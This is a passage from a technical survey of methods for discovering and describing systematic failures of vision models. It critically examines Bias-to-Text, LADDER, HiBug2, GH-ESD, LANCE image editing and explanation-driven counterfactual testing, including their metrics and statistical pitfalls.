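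Bias-to-Text, run on the same classes, often returned keywords that matched very few images. The top keyword for the class "spotlight" was "street lamp", with a score of 3.32 and an accuracy of 0%, but the phrase appeared in only one image's caption. Seven of the ten keywords for that class matched three images or fewer. Bias-to-Text takes keywords only from the captions of misclassified images, so any keyword that appears in only one caption must have an accuracy of 0%.

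The Bias-to-Text score uses every image in the class, not just one, and a value of 3.32 suggests that the misclassified spotlights as a group look more like street lamps than the correctly classified ones do. But the failure hypothesis "the classifier fails on spotlights that look like street lamps" needs more than one clear example. Requiring a minimum number of images per keyword would remove the worst cases, but with 50 validation images per class, it would also remove most of the keywords.

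Other keywords nearly restated the class. For "bighorn", a wild sheep, the top two were "goat" and "sheep". The classifier got only one of the 17 images with "goat" in the caption right, but a developer learns little from knowing that bighorns look like goats. The researchers' own description was "rocky hillside", a setting that a developer could vary. For "loupe", a small magnifier, they wrote "person holding a magnifying glass". Bias-to-Text gave "magnifying glass" a score of −6.19 because the phrase on its own fits the images that the classifier got right. The classifier failed when the magnifying glass appeared with a person, and single keywords don't capture that combination.

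The researchers' phrase was never the top keyword, and it was among the top ten in only 5 of the 31 classes. When Lee and colleagues split each class by the top keyword, accuracy on the harder part averaged 45.2%, compared with 21.1% when they split by the researchers' phrases. Retraining with the researchers' phrases raised accuracy on the harder part from 21.1% to 28.7%. Retraining with the keywords didn't help, as accuracy went from 45.2% to 44.3%.

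This comparison favours the human phrases in two ways. Lee and colleagues chose the 31 classes because they had found failures in them, and they wrote the phrases while looking at the same validation images on which they measured the 21.1%. The difference is too large for these advantages to explain fully, and the human-described groups remained hard on ImageNet-V2, a separate test set. The annotators' interface also suggested ten keywords per class, which it had extracted automatically from captions. Keywords may therefore work best as prompts for a person who can see the images.

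### Sentences about what failing images lack

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. This suits the chest-drain case, where the failing X-rays share the lack of a drain, which PRIME's tags cannot express.

LADDER uses a learned projection to map the target model's internal features into an image-text embedding. For each class, it subtracts the average vector of the misclassified images from the average of the correctly classified ones. This is the Bias-to-Text difference with the sign reversed, computed from the target model's features instead of CLIP's. LADDER then ranks sentences from a collection of captions or radiology reports by how well they match the difference. The language model GPT-4o receives the top 200 sentences for photographs, or the top 100 for medical images, but not the images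 themselves, and proposes attributes that the target model may depend on.

For each proposed attribute, GPT-4o also writes test sentences that mention it in different contexts. LADDER averages the sentences' embeddings and measures how similar each image is to the average. Images below a similarity threshold should lack the attribute, and they count as a failure slice if their error rate exceeds the class's error rate by at least 10%.

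For landbirds, the top sentences all placed the bird in a bamboo forest, the background that Bias-to-Text linked to errors on waterbirds. For pneumothorax, they mentioned chest tubes, so GPT-4o could name the drain even though the images had no drain labels. Sentences can also preserve relations that keywords lose. Ghosh and colleagues built a dataset in which one class always showed a yellow box to the left of a red box and the other showed the boxes in random positions. From the captions, LADDER correctly identified that the classifier depended on the arrangement. It also found dependences using text that does not describe the picture, such as patient age in the metadata or a setting in the image file for how pixel values translate into brightness.

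LADDER uses the target model's own features, even though they were a poor basis for grouping in the experiments with Domino and the SVM method. They suit LADDER better because if a model depends on the drain, its features must contain some trace of it, and the projection can pass that trace on. But the projection cannot recover an attribute that the target model does not represent. If a model misses small collapses because its features barely represent them, the retrieved sentences may not reveal this weakness. A low similarity to "chest tube" is also only indirect evidence that an X-ray shows no tube.

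Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER's precision-at-10 on medical images is about 50% higher than that of Domino and FACTS, another method that clusters errors in CLIP's embedding. *GH-ESD* ran LADDER on NICO++, a set of photographs with planted links between objects and their surroundings. LADDER scored 0.32 to 0.54 depending on the strength of the link, below the published scores for FACTS (0.56 to 0.62) but above those for Domino (0.24 to 0.27). LADDER's larger gain on medical images fits its design, since radiology reports contain detailed expert descriptions that captions of ordinary photographs lack.

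### Counting correct descriptions

Precision-at-10 measures whether a method retrieves the right images. It does not measure whether the words are right. Csurka and colleagues therefore defined the description itself as the task, under the name *language-based error explainability*. Given a set of sentences $S$, the correct answers are

$$S^*_\beta=\{\,s\in S:\ \omega_s<\omega_{\text{avg}}-\beta\,\}$$

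where $\omega_{\text{avg}}$ is the target model's average performance on all images and $\omega_s$ is its average on the images to which sentence $s$ applies. The user sets the margin $\beta$. Suppose a model averages 70% and $\beta$ is 10 points. "A street in heavy fog" is a correct answer if the model averages 55% on foggy streets, while "a street with parked cars" at 66% is not.

The *hardness ratio* is the share of returned sentences that are correct answers. The *coverage ratio* is the share of a cluster's images to which a returned sentence applies, averaged over the sentences. A method needs to score well on both, because "a street" could apply to every image in a cluster without explaining any failure, and a sentence about fog could describe a real weakness unrelated to the cluster. Csurka and colleagues also measure how many of the correct answers a method finds.

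The second ratio shows the flaw that let Domino choose "a bearded man" for a cluster of sleds in the invented example. To avoid this flaw, one of the variants that Csurka and colleagues propose keeps a sentence only if it is also highly similar to the hard cluster.

All of this requires a fixed set of sentences, which Csurka and colleagues acknowledge as a practical limitation. With a fixed set, evaluators can work out every correct answer in advance. They can't do this for a method that writes its own sentences, so they have to rely on planted shortcuts or an expert-written list of failures.

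### Tag combinations and hypotheses about single objects

Object detection makes description harder because one image may contain twenty objects, only one of which the detector misses. A caption of the whole scene may not mention the missed object, and even if it does, the cause of the miss may be the object's relation to something else. The phrase "bicycle partly hidden by a person" describes such a relation more precisely than the tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded".

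*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) extends the tag-based approach to such tasks. A GPT model compares pairs of images to find attributes on which they differ, and also suggests attributes that should make the task difficult. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the whole image, including lighting and resolution. Each attribute has a fixed list of tags, and the model assigns one of them to every image. HiBug2 then examines combinations of tags, starting with single tags and adding one at a time. Adding a tag never increases the number of matching images, so once a combination matches fewer than 10, the search can skip every longer combination that contains it. This and other shortcuts made the search 510 times as fast as a naive one.

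HiBug2 removes a combination if the target model does better on it than on the shorter combination it extends. This filter is much weaker than PRIME's necessity test, because when a tag has no effect, accuracy will still be slightly lower by chance in about half of cases, and HiBug2 will keep the longer description. Chen and colleagues then rank the remaining groups by performance, which puts the worst first but leaves a long list. When Zhang and colleagues ran HiBug2 on their benchmark, it returned 3,666 groups.

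*GH-ESD* returned 102 hypotheses, each a full phrase. Some come from the general knowledge of a language model, which is prompted for cases where a detector might overlook a given object or mistake something else for it. Others come from the data. The language model lists attributes to examine, such as occlusion, and a vision-language model captions individual regions for each attribute. The language model then collects the values from these captions, such as "by a person" or "by a car", and turns each into a phrase such as "bicycle obscured by a person".

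To match a hypothesis $h$ with an object or error region $u$, Zhang and colleagues give the vision-language model the image, the region's coordinates and the hypothesis, and ask for a yes or a no. They don't use the answer itself. They take the raw scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ that the model assigns to the two words before it answers, and compute

$$c_h(u)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

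The result lies between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "yes" gives 0.88. On part of the benchmark, the formula worked much better than asking the model for an answer directly, with an average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.23 when the model gave a number and 0.18 when it chose "yes", "no" or "not sure". A vision-language model also matched hypotheses better than an image-text embedding did. On NICO++, with planted links at their strongest, precision-at-10 was 0.69 with Qwen2.5-VL, the model Zhang and colleagues chose, and 0.51 with the embedding model SigLIP, which was about 100 times as fast.

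*GH-ESD* then tests whether errors become more common as the matching score rises. It discards objects that score 0.5 or less, sorts the rest by score and moves a window along the ranking. In each window with at least five objects, it fits a straight line to the errors as a function of the score. It keeps the hypothesis if the slope in any window exceeds 0.2. *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the work, gives the example of "bicycle at night", which was rejected because the detectors made fewer errors on the bicycles that matched it best.

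Zhang and colleagues tested *GH-ESD* on GESD, a benchmark they built for the purpose. It has 21 failure slices for object detection. The table gives the precision of each method's 5, 10 and 20 best matches, with HiBug2 listed twice because they ran it with two different language models:

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GH-ESD* | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2 with GPT | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
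| HiBug2 with Gemini | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The lead at ten images is 0.10, or about 21 of the 210 images that the measure counts. *SliceLens* had reported a lead of 0.42, but its strongest competitor was the original HiBug, which scored 0.31. Adding HiBug2 to the comparison removed most of that lead. The remaining lead grows with the number of images, which suggests that both methods find a few clear examples and that full phrases help more with the less obvious ones.

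### Whether chance can pass the trend test

The largest of many noisy slopes tends to be large even when there is no trend. If five objects have evenly spaced scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and the detector misses only the one scoring 0.94, the fitted slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold of 0.2. Five evenly spaced scores above 0.5 can't produce a positive slope below 0.8, because the scores are so close together and each error counts as a full step from 0 to 1. In a window of this size, a threshold of 0.2 therefore has the same effect as a threshold of zero.

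Now suppose that the detector fails on a random 30% of objects, regardless of the hypothesis. A window of five such objects has a positive slope with a probability of 0.33. With ten separate windows, or 50 objects, the probability that at least one slope is positive is

$$1-(1-0.33)^{10}\approx 0.98$$

The test would then accept almost any irrelevant hypothesis. Larger windows reduce the problem only slowly. With the same error rate and scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a single window would need about 1,000 objects for a slope of 0.2 to be two standard errors above zero.

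How much this affects *GH-ESD* depends on the usual window size, and Zhang and colleagues give only the minimum. The windows are probably much larger than five, since the test rejected "very distant cars" for an inconsistent trend. In *SliceLens*, a window contains every object above a moving score threshold, so most windows are large. But the last windows contain only the few objects with the highest scores, and the steepest slope can come from them. The rule also doesn't check for a consistent rise, although Zhang and colleagues describe it that way. Errors could increase in one window and decrease in all the others.

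Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which requires a Spearman's rank correlation (a measure of how consistently one quantity rises with another) of at least 0.5 and a *p*-value below 0.05. They scored each rule by F1, which measures how well it kept the hypotheses that matched the benchmark and rejected the rest. The stricter rule scored 0.78 and the slope rule 0.77. The result also held after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. But the benchmark contains far fewer chance errors than a real detector would produce, so these results may overstate how well the rules screen out chance findings.

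A permutation test can test whether the steepest slope in any dataset is steeper than chance would produce. An auditor could shuffle the errors among the objects many times, compute the steepest slope each time, and keep the hypothesis only if the real slope exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. The comparison is fair because each shuffle repeats the same choice of windows.

### A benchmark without unlisted failures

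To build GESD, Zhang and colleagues ran four object detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, traffic and faces. Three computer vision researchers studied the pooled errors and wrote 42 failure descriptions, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these descriptions and correcting the objects' outlines. Finally, Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer.

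Without the last step, the benchmark would penalise a method for finding a genuine failure missing from the experts' list. Domino's evaluation on trained models may have had this problem. However, the step removes such failures instead of giving credit for them. GESD can therefore measure how well a method recovers failures that three experts recognised, but not whether it finds any they overlooked.

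It also makes the trend test look safer than it is. In real data, errors are scattered, and some will line up with an irrelevant hypothesis by chance. In GESD, a hypothesis about a kind of object that appears in none of the slices has no errors to match, so its slope is zero and even a very loose test rejects it. The close agreement between the slope rule and the stricter rule is therefore expected, whether or not the slope rule works on an ordinary detector.

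The replacement may also explain some high scores for wrong descriptions. Zhang and colleagues list the best-matching hypothesis for each expert slice:

| Expert's description | Best-matching hypothesis | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane outline too large when something hides part of it | airplanes with custom paint jobs | 0.9 |
| Person in a car missed | out of focus person | 0.9 |
| Apple logo taken for an apple | partially occluded apple | 0.7 |
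| Dumpster taken for a truck | dumpsters or large bins that look like a truck | 1.0 |
| Stroller taken for a bicycle | folding bicycle | 0.2 |

The hypothesis scores 0.9 even though paint has nothing to do with occlusion. This is probably because few airplane errors fall outside the occlusion slice, so a phrase that picks out airplane errors of any kind will mostly select errors in that slice. A developer who acted on this hypothesis would collect photographs of painted airplanes and probably see no improvement. The method can also get the words exactly right, as in the dumpster hypothesis, but precision-at-10 hardly distinguishes the two cases.

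Zhang and colleagues compared the wording separately and found that 74% of *GH-ESD*'s hypotheses matched an expert description and 90% of the expert descriptions had a match. The figures for HiBug2 were 36% and 71%. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that also wrote *GH-ESD*'s hypotheses, so its judgments may have been biased toward its own phrasing. HiBug2's combinations of tags also resemble an expert's sentences less than *GH-ESD*'s hypotheses do.

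Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge alone reached a precision-at-10 of 0.62. Those from region captions alone reached 0.21, and the two sources together reached 0.73. A language model can apparently anticipate most of the failures that experts describe after studying a detector's errors, which is useful to a developer who wants a quick check for familiar problems. But captions are the part of the method that could reveal a peculiarity of one dataset, and the benchmark gives them little opportunity to do so because it consists of failures that experts found worth naming.

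Outside GESD, *GH-ESD* scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds, but the prompt told the language model that the dataset's makers had moved birds onto different backgrounds, which nearly reveals the answer. The NICO++ prompt also listed the dataset's six kinds of surroundings.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hypothesis "bicycle partially occluded by a person" to retrain a detector, giving more weight to groups of objects with high loss. Average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images reached 28.6. But the weighted retraining used a learning rate five times as high, so the experiment does not show how much of the extra gain came from the hypothesis.

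## Generating and editing images to test a proposed attribute

The methods described so far test a failure hypothesis on existing images, and few of those may fit it. A text-to-image model can produce thousands of images of flies on flowers, and an editing model can add a flower to an existing photograph so the auditor can compare two nearly identical pictures. Both approaches work only if the new image shows the labeled class. Otherwise, the auditor will count the generator's error as a failure of the target model.

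### From failures to captions and back to images

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, searched for failures without existing test images. They prompted Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and gave the results to ResNet-50, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet. They counted only gross errors, in which none of the classifier's top three labels belonged to the same family as the true class in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy.

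The captioner Flamingo then described the misclassified images in short sentences. It had to continue the original prompt, which kept the word "fly" in every caption. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. Each caption $z$ is a failure hypothesis about the class $y$, and the hypothesis is true if

$$P(f(x)\neq y\mid z,y)>P(f(x)\neq y\mid y)$$

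Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for image $x$. The left side is the failure rate on new images that Imagen generates from the caption, and the right side is the failure rate on images from the plain prompt. If the left side is higher, the method shortens the caption by trying each sentence separately and dropping adjectives from the best one. For flies, the shortened caption was "it is on a flower".

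| Class | Added sentence | Any gross error, plain prompt | Any gross error, with sentence | Specific confusion | Confusion rate, plain prompt | Confusion rate, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | it is on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | chain-link fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.11% | 0.64% | snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

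Wiles and colleagues estimated each confusion rate by generating images until 20 showed the confusion. To find 20 flies labelled as bees, they needed about 1.4 million images from the plain prompt and 2,800 images of flies on flowers, a 500-fold rise in the rate. A count of 20 has a standard error of about 22%, so the ratio of two such rates is accurate to within a factor of about two, and chance cannot explain the rise. Bias-to-Text found a similar confusion for ants on flowers.

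### Whether the generator drew a fly

Even when the prompt specified a fly on a flower, the classifier labeled only about one image in 140 as a bee. Bees are common on flowers, so a generator trained on pictures from the web might occasionally draw a bee when prompted for a fly on a flower. If Imagen did this once in 140 images, a perfect classifier would produce the same confusion rate.

Wiles and colleagues measured how often Imagen draws the wrong thing by generating ten images for each of 200 classes. Of these 2,000 images, 3.95% did not show the right class and 1.45% showed something from a different WordNet family. The second figure is twice the rate of "bee" answers and three times the overall failure rate for the plain fly prompt. Imagen's errors were uneven, with porcupines systematically wrong, so flies may have been less affected. But the 2,000 images came from class names alone,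 and longer prompts give the generator more to get wrong. One image generated from a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side showed the lemon but no saltshaker. Only the left side of the inequality uses longer prompts, so such errors make a hypothesis look truer than it is.

Other generators gave similar results. Among 30 images from DALL·E 2, the number of flies misclassified as bees rose from 0 to 9 when the prompt mentioned a flower. With Stable Diffusion, the number of failures on crayfish rose from 4 to 16 when the prompt mentioned a net. The effect is therefore not specific to Imagen, but all three generators were trained on similar pictures and could share a tendency to draw bees on flowers.

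Real photographs avoid this problem. Wiles and colleagues collected 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. Adding the flower to the query raised the number of flies labelled as bees from zero to two, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish labelled as chain-link fences from zero to four. If the flower and net made no difference, both bee errors would still fall among the flower photographs 25% of the time, and all four fence errors would fall among the net photographs 6% of the time. Both increases are in the expected direction, but there are too few photographs to confirm the effect.

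A larger check covered 36 further confusions, using the first 100 search results for each query and five ResNet-50 classifiers. In six cases, the confusion occurred on real photographs and became more common with the added description. For example, the share of robins labelled as hummingbirds rose from 1.1% to 10.3% when the robins were flying. In the other 30 cases, the confusion never occurred with either query. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 photographs were too few, which is a good explanation where the rate on generated images was around 1%. But the small sample can't explain the white envelope with a red dot, which the classifier called a ping-pong ball in 75% of generated images, or the white, fluffy feather boa, which it called a Maltese dog in 42%. At those rates, the classifier would have made dozens of errors on 100 matching photographs. Either the search returned the wrong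 photographs or many of the generated images did not look like an envelope or a feather boa.

Failure rates on generated images also don't apply to photographs. On ImageNet's test images, the classifier made gross errors on 8% of flies and 16% of Persian cats, far more than on the images Imagen generated from the plain prompts. The generated images were probably more typical examples of each class, but they were less typical in other respects. About 9% of the crayfish were blue, a colour that occurs in roughly one real crayfish in 10,000.

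The search is also limited to failures that appear in the images Imagen generates, because Flamingo describes only those images. It missed a worse failure that Wiles and colleagues found when they wrote a prompt for Persian cats walking in snow. The failure rate for that prompt was 8.15%, about 13 times the rate for the green background that the search had found.

### How LANCE edits a photograph

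LANCE, the method Prabhu and colleagues used to replace the huskies with schnauzers, starts from a real photograph, so the class is present before the edit. In one example, a classifier recognises a howler monkey with 98% confidence. The photograph's caption describes a black monkey in a tree with green leaves. When LANCE changes "green" to "orange" in the caption and edits the photograph to match, the classifier predicts "gorilla" with 75% confidence.

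The captioner BLIP-2 writes the caption, which must be at least 20 words long so that there is enough to change. A language model then rewrites it, changing only one of five factors: the subject, an object, the background, an adjective, or the *domain*, such as photograph or painting. To train this model, Prabhu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate about 600 example edits and fine-tuned the smaller LLaMA-7B on them. They checked 500 of its edits by hand and found that 89% changed the intended factor.

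A text filter then screens out edits that could make the label wrong. A sentence-embedding model discards an edit if the new words are too close in meaning to the class name, so "dog" cannot become "cat" in a photograph labelled "dog". The filter was correct in most of the 500 cases, but it compares only words. For the class "space bar", it allowed "typewriter" to become "stapler" because neither word is close in meaning to "space bar", and the edit removed the space bar along with the typewriter.

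To edit the photograph with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, LANCE first has to find noise from which the model would reproduce the original. It runs the denoising steps backwards from the photograph to noise and records the path, $z_0, z_1, \ldots, z_K$. Running forwards again doesn't lead exactly back to the photograph. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the caption and one with an empty text, and exaggerates the difference between them to follow the caption more closely. This also exaggerates small errors. LANCE corrects them by adjusting the embedding of the empty text, $\varnothing_k$, separately at each step $k$:

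$$\min_{\varnothing_k}\ \lVert z_{k-1}-S_{k-1}(\hat z_k,\varnothing_k,c)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ is the next point on the recorded path, and $S_{k-1}$ is the point the generator reaches from its current state $\hat z_k$ with caption $c$. Keeping the two close at every step leads the generator back to the original photograph.

Changing even one word of the caption can make the generator produce a different scene. LANCE prevents this with *prompt-to-prompt*. The generator's cross-attention maps specify which parts of the image each word influences. LANCE copies these maps from the original run into the new one, so that the orange leaves appear where the green ones were. For a fraction of the generation steps, it also copies the self-attention maps, which relate parts of the image to one another. A high fraction preserves the layout but can block a large change, such as a new background.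 LANCE tries six fractions from 0.4 to 0.9 and evaluates the results with CLIP.

### What the CLIP filter is meant to do

The filter compares two changes in CLIP's embedding. One is the change from the old image $x$ to the new image $x'$, and the other is the change from the old caption $c$ to the new caption $c'$. With $E_I$ and $E_T$ as CLIP's image and text encoders, the *directional similarity* is

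$$d=\frac{(E_I(x')-E_I(x))\cdot(E_T(c')-E_T(c))}{\lVert E_I(x')-E_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_T(c')-E_T(c)\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. If the caption and the image both changed from green leaves to orange ones, $d$ should be clearly positive. If the image changed in some unrelated way, $d$ should be near zero.

Prabhu and colleagues print the formula as $1-d$, and their algorithm keeps an edit if this value is above 0.2. Taken literally, the rule would keep every edit with $d$ below 0.8, including one in exactly the wrong direction ($d=-1$), and would reject a perfect edit ($d=1$).

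The origins of the formula and the threshold suggest what went wrong. The measure comes from *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021), which used it to train an image generator. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) gives that training loss as one minus the cosine, which training minimizes. The threshold of 0.2 comes from *InstructPix2Pix* (2022), which applied it to the cosine similarity itself. *InstructPix2Pix* generated 100 image pairs for each pair of captions, removed those below the threshold and kept up to four with the highest similarity. *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026) also uses the plain cosine as a reward for good edits. LANCE's filter therefore makes sense only if it keeps edits with $d$ above 0.2.

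That is still a lenient test. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, so only $0.2^2=4\%$ of the squared length of the image change lies along the direction of the text change. The filter doesn't check whether the other 96% is harmless. A much stricter threshold might reject most good edits, because image and text changes rarely line up closely in CLIP's embedding. LANCE also requires the new image to stay fairly similar to the old one and to match the new caption better than it matches the old caption.

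### Accuracy on the edited images

Prabhu and colleagues applied LANCE to 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognise by their surroundings. LANCE produced 781 edited images from the 750 validation photographs in these classes. For each target model, they report its accuracy on the edited images minus its accuracy on the originals.

As a reconstruction control, LANCE inverted each photograph and regenerated it with the caption unchanged. As a random-edit baseline, it had a language model replace a randomly chosen word in the caption instead of making a planned change to one factor.

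| Target model | Original photographs | Reconstructed | Random edits | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 78.81% | 74.01% |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 81.91% | 79.00% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 85.79% | 81.18% |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 50.13% | 48.27% |

LANCE's edits lowered the accuracy of all four models by between 4.2 and 8.0 points. The standard error of each drop is roughly two points if the images are independent, so the drops are probably not due to chance. Random edits also lowered accuracy for three of the models. For CLIP, which was also used to filter the edits, accuracy fell by 6.1 points with random edits and 8.0 with LANCE's. The advantage of LANCE's edits disappears when an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the model's top five. By that measure, random edits were harder than LANCE's for both ResNet-50 and CLIP.

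The reconstruction control shows that inverting and regenerating a photograph does not by itself lower accuracy. But the reconstructions add no new content, so this control can't detect damage that occurs only when the editor changes something, such as a distorted or missing object. LANCE's edits also move the images much further from the originals. Their Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, was 55.4, compared with 13.6 for the reconstructions. The random edits, at 51.6, are a better control for such damage because they alter the images about as much as LANCE's edits do.

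### How much of the drop label drift could explain

Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited images. On scales from 1 to 5, the images scored 4.2 for realism, 3.7 for whether the edit had succeeded and 4.5 for whether all the changes served the edit. The raters judged the original label still plausible for 95% of the images. Prabhu and colleagues take this as confirmation that their checks work, but the remaining 5% matters when accuracy drops by only a few points.

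If an edited image no longer shows the class, a model that gives the original label is wrong about the image, and a model that gives a different label counts as having failed. Suppose this *label drift* affects 5% of the edited images and that every affected image counts as an error. ResNet-50 would have labelled 79.86% of these images correctly without the drift, so it loses

$$0.05\times 79.86\approx 4.0\ \text{points}$$

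That is about two-thirds of its 5.8-point drop. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Target model | Drop in accuracy | Part due to 5% label drift | Remaining drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 3.99 | 1.86 |
| ViT-B | 6.42 | 4.27 | 2.15 |
| ConvNeXt | 4.24 | 4.27 | −0.03 |
| CLIP | 7.98 | 2.81 | 5.17 |

Label drift could account for ConvNeXt's entire drop. This is close to a worst case for LANCE, because a model may still give the original label after the object has gone, especially if it relies on the surroundings. But the 5% drift rate comes from only 50 images and could easily be too low. A rate of 7.3% would explain all of ResNet-50's drop.

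Drift may also distort the comparison between types of edit, because some types may destroy the object more often than others. Background changes affected the models most, followed by domain changes, and raters also found the label plausible least often for these two types, at 93%, compared with 99% for adjectives. With only ten rated images per type, this pattern may be a coincidence.

Another weakness of the accuracy comparison is that LANCE produced many more edits for some classes than for others, for example more for "swimming cap" than for "hockey puck". Suppose a model labels 90% of one class correctly and 60% of another. With equal numbers of photographs, its accuracy is 75%. If 80% of the edited images come from the harder class, its accuracy on them will be 66%, even if no edit affects any prediction. "Swimming cap" was one of the hardest classes and had many edits, so part of the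 drop in accuracy may come from the changed mix of classes. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing each edited image with its own original. Prabhu and colleagues do this when they measure changes in the model's confidence, but not when they measure accuracy.

The individual discoveries still have value. In the dog-sled example, anyone can see that the sled is still in the picture. ResNet-50 labels some of the edited images "golden retriever" or "Pomeranian", which are ImageNet classes and correctly name something in the image. But huskies have their own classes too, and ResNet-50 still labeled the original photograph "dog sled". This suggests that it treats huskies as evidence for a sled and other breeds as evidence against one. Its confidence in "dog sled" also fell for other breeds that commonly pull sleds. The average drop in accuracy is much weaker evidence, because nobody has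 checked most of the images behind it to see whether the class is still visible.

### Edits that change more than the prompt asks for

An edit that preserves the class can still mislead if it changes a second attribute. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the editor also changed the person's apparent gender and made the figure more muscular, and when it changed "people" to "athletes", the editor changed their apparent race. A request for someone "stylish" could add makeup, and "middle-aged woman" changed the clothes as well as the signs of age. If a target model then fails on the lifeguard image, the cause could be the occupation, the gender or the build. Prabhu and colleagues inspected all the edited images and removed eight more with such problems.

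Newer editors still make unrequested changes. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) gave occupation prompts to FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Edit and found that the results shifted towards the stereotypical gender at rates of 84% and 86%, respectively. Describing the person's appearance in the prompt reduced unwanted changes but also made the requested edits less successful, so an auditor can't solve the problem simply by telling the editor to leave everything else alone.

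Prompt wording that should make no difference can also affect the result. In *Causal-Adapter* (2025), an edit that made a man "old" added glasses or left them out, depending on the prompt used to invert the photograph. An auditor who used only the prompt that led to added glasses could mistake a model's weakness on glasses for a weakness on age.

Some methods use the target model to guide the edit, and these can change several attributes at once for a different reason. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) examined methods that move an image straight towards the classifier's decision boundary. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, this direction mixes all the attributes that occur together in its training data. One such edit changed hair colour, gender and makeup together. The edit may reveal that the classifier relies on one or more of these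 attributes, but not which.

### Checking an edit before using it

Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT) finds the attribute to test in the explanations of the target model, a vision-language model. It prompts the model to answer a question about an image and then explain its answer. If the explanation for answering "rugby" is that the ball is oval, the method replaces the ball with a round one and repeats the question.

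The first version, in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), ran 120 tests without automatically checking the edited images. The language model that wrote the edits was instructed to change only one element, but one example in its instructions both turned a male firefighter into a woman and replaced the fire hose with a cello. Because both changed, a different answer to that image could not show that the hose had mattered.

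Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, added a check on where the image changed. A detector and a segmentation model mark the region $M$ that the edit is supposed to affect. For an added object they use the new image, since the old one doesn't contain it, and otherwise they use the original. The method aligns the two images to correct for small shifts, then marks each pixel as changed, $\Delta(p)=1$, or unchanged, $\Delta(p)=0$, according to differences in colour and local structure. It computes the share of changed pixels inside and outside the region:

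$$r_{\text{in}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\Delta(p),\qquad r_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{|\overline M|}\sum_{p\notin M}\Delta(p)$$

The edit passes if $r_{\text{in}}$ is above 10% and $r_{\text{out}}$ is below 30%. If it fails, the editor tries once more, and about 20% of failed edits pass on this second try. The method excludes the rest from scoring.

EDCT needs this check because its judge, a language model, reads the edit instruction and the target model's answers but does not see the edited image. In one test, the editor had to replace the strings of a racket with a solid surface, and the target model still mentioned strings. That answer is wrong if the strings are gone, but the judge would have marked it wrong even if the editor had left them in place and the answer was correct. In LANCE, by contrast, errors arise when an edit removes something that should have stayed.

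The thresholds allow both problems. If the region covers 10% of the image, an edit can pass when the changed pixels inside the region make up only 1% of the image and those outside it make up almost 27%. Changes inside the region aren't checked further, so an edit that turns a woman into a male lifeguard could pass as easily as one that changes only her clothes. A mask around one object also doesn't suit LANCE's most damaging edits, because a new background or a switch from photograph to painting is supposed to change pixels nearly everywhere.

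To validate the automatic check, two people judged 128 edits. The check agreed with one person on 115 edits (90%) and with the other on 122 (95%), while the two people agreed with each other on 111 (87%). Agreement was high partly because most of the edits were good. One person accepted at least 100 of them and the other at least 112, so a check that approved every edit would have matched them at least 78% and 88% of the time. The automatic check adds some information beyond that, but the agreement figures don't show how many bad edits it catches.

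Ding and colleagues used the method to test six vision-language models on 300 image-question pairs from everyday scenes, driving and spatial reasoning. A model passed a test only if its answer fitted the edited image and its explanation no longer cited evidence that the edit had removed. The answer did not always have to change. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still call it a car after the headlights are removed, as long as it stops citing them. Pass rates ranged from 44% for Gemma3-27B to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the rugby example, the target model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval.

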